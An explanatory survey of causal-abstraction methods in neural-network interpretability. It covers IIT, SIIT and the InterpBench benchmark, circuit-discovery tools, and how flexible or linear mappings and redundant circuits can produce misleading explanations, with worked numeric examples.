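The third experiment shows most clearly that a network can answer correctly without following the assigned algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The assigned algorithm first compares the verb phrases of the two sentences, then uses the result to compare the whole sentences. With data augmentation, BERT answered perfectly, but its interchange accuracy was very low. IIT brought both accuracies close to 100%.

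The choice of units also mattered. With BERT, IIT worked less well when the verb phrase comparison had to happen in the first few layers, but almost perfectly from layer 6 onwards. In the digit task, IIT did not work with layers close to the output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT for patients with type 1 diabetes, warns that different assignments can give different results. If IIT fails, the algorithm may be wrong for the task, or the designer may have picked units that cannot carry it out.

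### Units that have no role but still act

IIT never swaps the values of units that have no assigned role. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these units can then take part in the computation unnoticed. They use the function 3x + 2 as an example. Suppose a network computes it as

y = u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + 2, with u_1 = 3x, u_2 = x and u_3 = −x

and only u_1 has a role. For a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4:

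| Swapped unit | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| u_1 | 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14 | 14 |
| u_2 | 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 | 5 |
| u_3 | 3 + 1 − 4 + 2 = 2 | 5 |

IIT checks only the swap of u_1, which succeeds. Someone who concluded that u_2 and u_3 do nothing would be wrong.

Gupta and colleagues' stricter version, SIIT, also swaps units without a role and penalises any change in the output:

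Σ_(b,s) Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

where U is such a unit and y_b is the correct answer for the base. Units without a role may still add a constant to the output, since swapping a constant changes nothing.

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a short program that a tool called Tracr can translate into a transformer. Tracr's own transformers are poor test cases because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. The researchers therefore trained new transformers to implement the same circuits. The remaining model performs indirect object identification, completing a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana".

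They evaluated SIIT on 16 of the models. With plain IIT, swapping parts outside the circuit often changed the output. With SIIT it rarely did, and the weights were distributed much like those of ordinarily trained transformers. But setting the outside parts to zero instead of swapping them did change the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, although many researchers consider setting values to zero an unreliable test because it can put a network in a state that never occurs naturally.

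### Grading the tools that search for circuits

Researchers have written programs that search a trained network for the circuit behind a given behaviour. The correct circuit is usually unknown, so researchers have judged these programs against circuits worked out by hand, which may be wrong. InterpBench allows these programs to be tested against known circuits.

Gupta and colleagues tested five tools. ACDC removes connections and measures the effect on the output. One version of subnetwork probing learns which units it can switch off, and another learns which connections it can switch off. Edge attribution patching estimates each connection's effect from the network's gradients, and the fifth tool improves these estimates with integrated gradients.

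ACDC identified the correct connections significantly better than every other method except the version with integrated gradients. Its advantage over subnetwork probing on units was clear (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison on hand-made circuits found the two about equally good. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC and the integrated gradients version are equally good, but a test on 16 models could easily have missed a modest difference.

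The ranking may not carry over to other networks. The gradients in the SIIT models were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until every swap on the validation data succeeded. Such small gradients would put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to language models. Each InterpBench model also runs only one algorithm, while a language model uses the same units for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues see the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a tool that fails on such small models is unlikely to succeed on large ones.

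### When the mapping does the work

IIT starts with chosen units and changes the network. To explain an existing network, researchers instead leave it unchanged and look for the variable inside it. Since a variable may be spread over many units, they often use distributed alignment search. This method maps a layer's values to new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and maps the result back. Training adjusts the mapping to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

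If the mapping can be any reversible function, it can do the computation itself. Suppose a layer only copies length, width and price, and the later layers first multiply width by price and then multiply by length. This network never computes the area. Now choose a mapping that replaces length with length × width and leaves the other two values alone:

| | Values in the layer | Coordinates after mapping |
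|---|---|---|
| Base | 2, 3, 5 | 6, 3, 5 |
| Source | 4, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 |
| Base after the swap | 2.67, 3, 5 | 8, 3, 5 |

Converting back gives a length of 8/3, so the network computes 8/3 × 3 × 5 = 40. It passes this swap and every other one, even though the area exists only in the mapping.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that any algorithm is a causal abstraction, in the sense researchers usually test, of any network that solves the same task, if the mapping between them is unrestricted and some further conditions hold. These include that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that setting a layer's values can produce every output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.

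Their experiments show that such mappings can also be learned. In one task, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether the inputs were either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear mappings, interchange accuracy fell in the third layer, which would suggest that the network represents the two comparisons earlier. With flexible mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer supported this conclusion. The most flexible mapping reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

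They found the same for indirect object identification in the Pythia language models. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but flexible mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training.

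The results are less extreme than the theorem for an algorithm that stores one whole input as its intermediate variable. Its interchange accuracy stayed near 50% with every mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the mapping still not being flexible enough. The mappings for the language models also failed on names that were not in the mappings' training data, so a test with entirely new names would have revealed this failure.

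### Are linear mappings safe?

The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, which cannot compute a product such as length × width. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when researchers have reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly. Researchers disagree about whether networks generally do. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do contain such variables. But Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

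Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Suppose a layer contains a value a for gender and a value s for grammatical number. The later layers ignore a and predict "are" if s is positive. A linear mapping can use the coordinates a + s and a − s in place of a and s, and the intervention swaps only a + s.

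| | a | s | a + s | a − s | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man …" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman …" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

Swapping in the woman's value changes the verb to "are", as the absurd rule predicts. But the mapping created this link between gender and number, which the network never uses in ordinary operation. *Parasite Features* proves that a linear mapping of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. The researchers also found one for the gender rule in a billion-parameter language model.

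The gender rule is easy to reject because the model's ordinary sentences contradict it. The same error is harder to notice when the algorithm gives the right answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, solves over 99% of two-digit additions, and it might do so by carrying a one when the last digits add up to more than 9. If so, replacing the carry value for 27 + 64 with the value for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations, the linear mappings that researchers normally use, could not produce this effect, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could.

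Further tests suggested that the match was spurious. Removing the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this is not conclusive. But similar mappings could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do. Passing the test is weak evidence for the plausible algorithm if clearly wrong algorithms also pass.

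Another reply is to fix the mapping in advance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* simplifies a network by keeping some of its units and replacing others, then tests the simplified network by swapping the kept units' actual values, so a learned mapping cannot account for a successful test. IIT and SIIT also avoid the problem if the designer assigns whole units to each variable. But like weight-sparse training, they produce a new network rather than explain an existing one.

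### Several explanations for one network

Even with a strict mapping, more than one algorithm can pass. Suppose a layer contains the logarithms of length, width and price, and the output adds all three and converts the sum back to a cost. A linear mapping can replace log length and log width with their sum and difference. Swapping the sum has the same effect as swapping the area:

| Algorithm | Swapped value | Algorithm's result | Network's result |
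|---|---|---|---|
| (length × width) × price | log length + log width | 8 × 5 = 40 | 40 |
| length × (width × price) | log width + log price | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |

Both algorithms pass for every pair of floors, although their intermediate steps differ. The network adds all three logarithms at once, so neither algorithm describes it better than the other.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly without the rest of it. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could implement them. For both algorithms, they found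 assignments of units that passed all the swaps, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

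Some alternatives differ only in where they locate the same computation. Suppose a network has two copies of φ(x_1 − x_2) and two of φ(x_2 − x_1), adds up all four, and answers "true" if the total is above 0.5. This computes XOR, and so does any circuit with at least one copy of each unit. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 perfect circuits, all of which use the same algorithm.

Such backups also explain why different tests can find different circuits. If a researcher damages either copy in a working network, the other keeps the answer right, so neither seems to matter. If the researcher instead restores either copy in a network whose units are all damaged, the right answer returns, so both seem to matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that when parts depend on each other in sequence, damaging finds parts that restoring misses.

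### Does the problem remain in larger networks?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether large models have the same problem. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they do, though perhaps to a lesser degree. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network has so many combinations of connections that some add up to nearly the same result, and small differences do not matter as long as the right answer scores clearly higher than the others.

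*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of units within selected groups in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. Each subset came from a single group, so the models may contain other alternatives that the paper did not test.

Networks that behave identically can also differ in how many units they need. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks that determine without error whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units for which at least 90% of swaps succeeded had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that had the same training and is also perfectly accurate.

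Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. That does not help someone who wants to know whether the network computes the area. For that purpose, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a reason for every part an explanation leaves out, which is close to what SIIT enforces during training. They also suggest combining several kinds of test.

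It is also unclear how different the alternatives are. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in analyzing a circuit. It describes other research in which circuits with different parts performed the same computation, but its own circuits were not interchangeable in function.

Fixing a network's connections in advance does not determine which causal roles its units play after training. *FlyHack* (2026) studies a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of the real neurons. The circuits that met its criteria varied between trained versions of the model and with how the researcher represented the circuit. The paper concludes that the map is valuable because it makes rival explanations specific enough to test by intervention, and that each explanation should state the trained network and the kind of intervention for which it holds.
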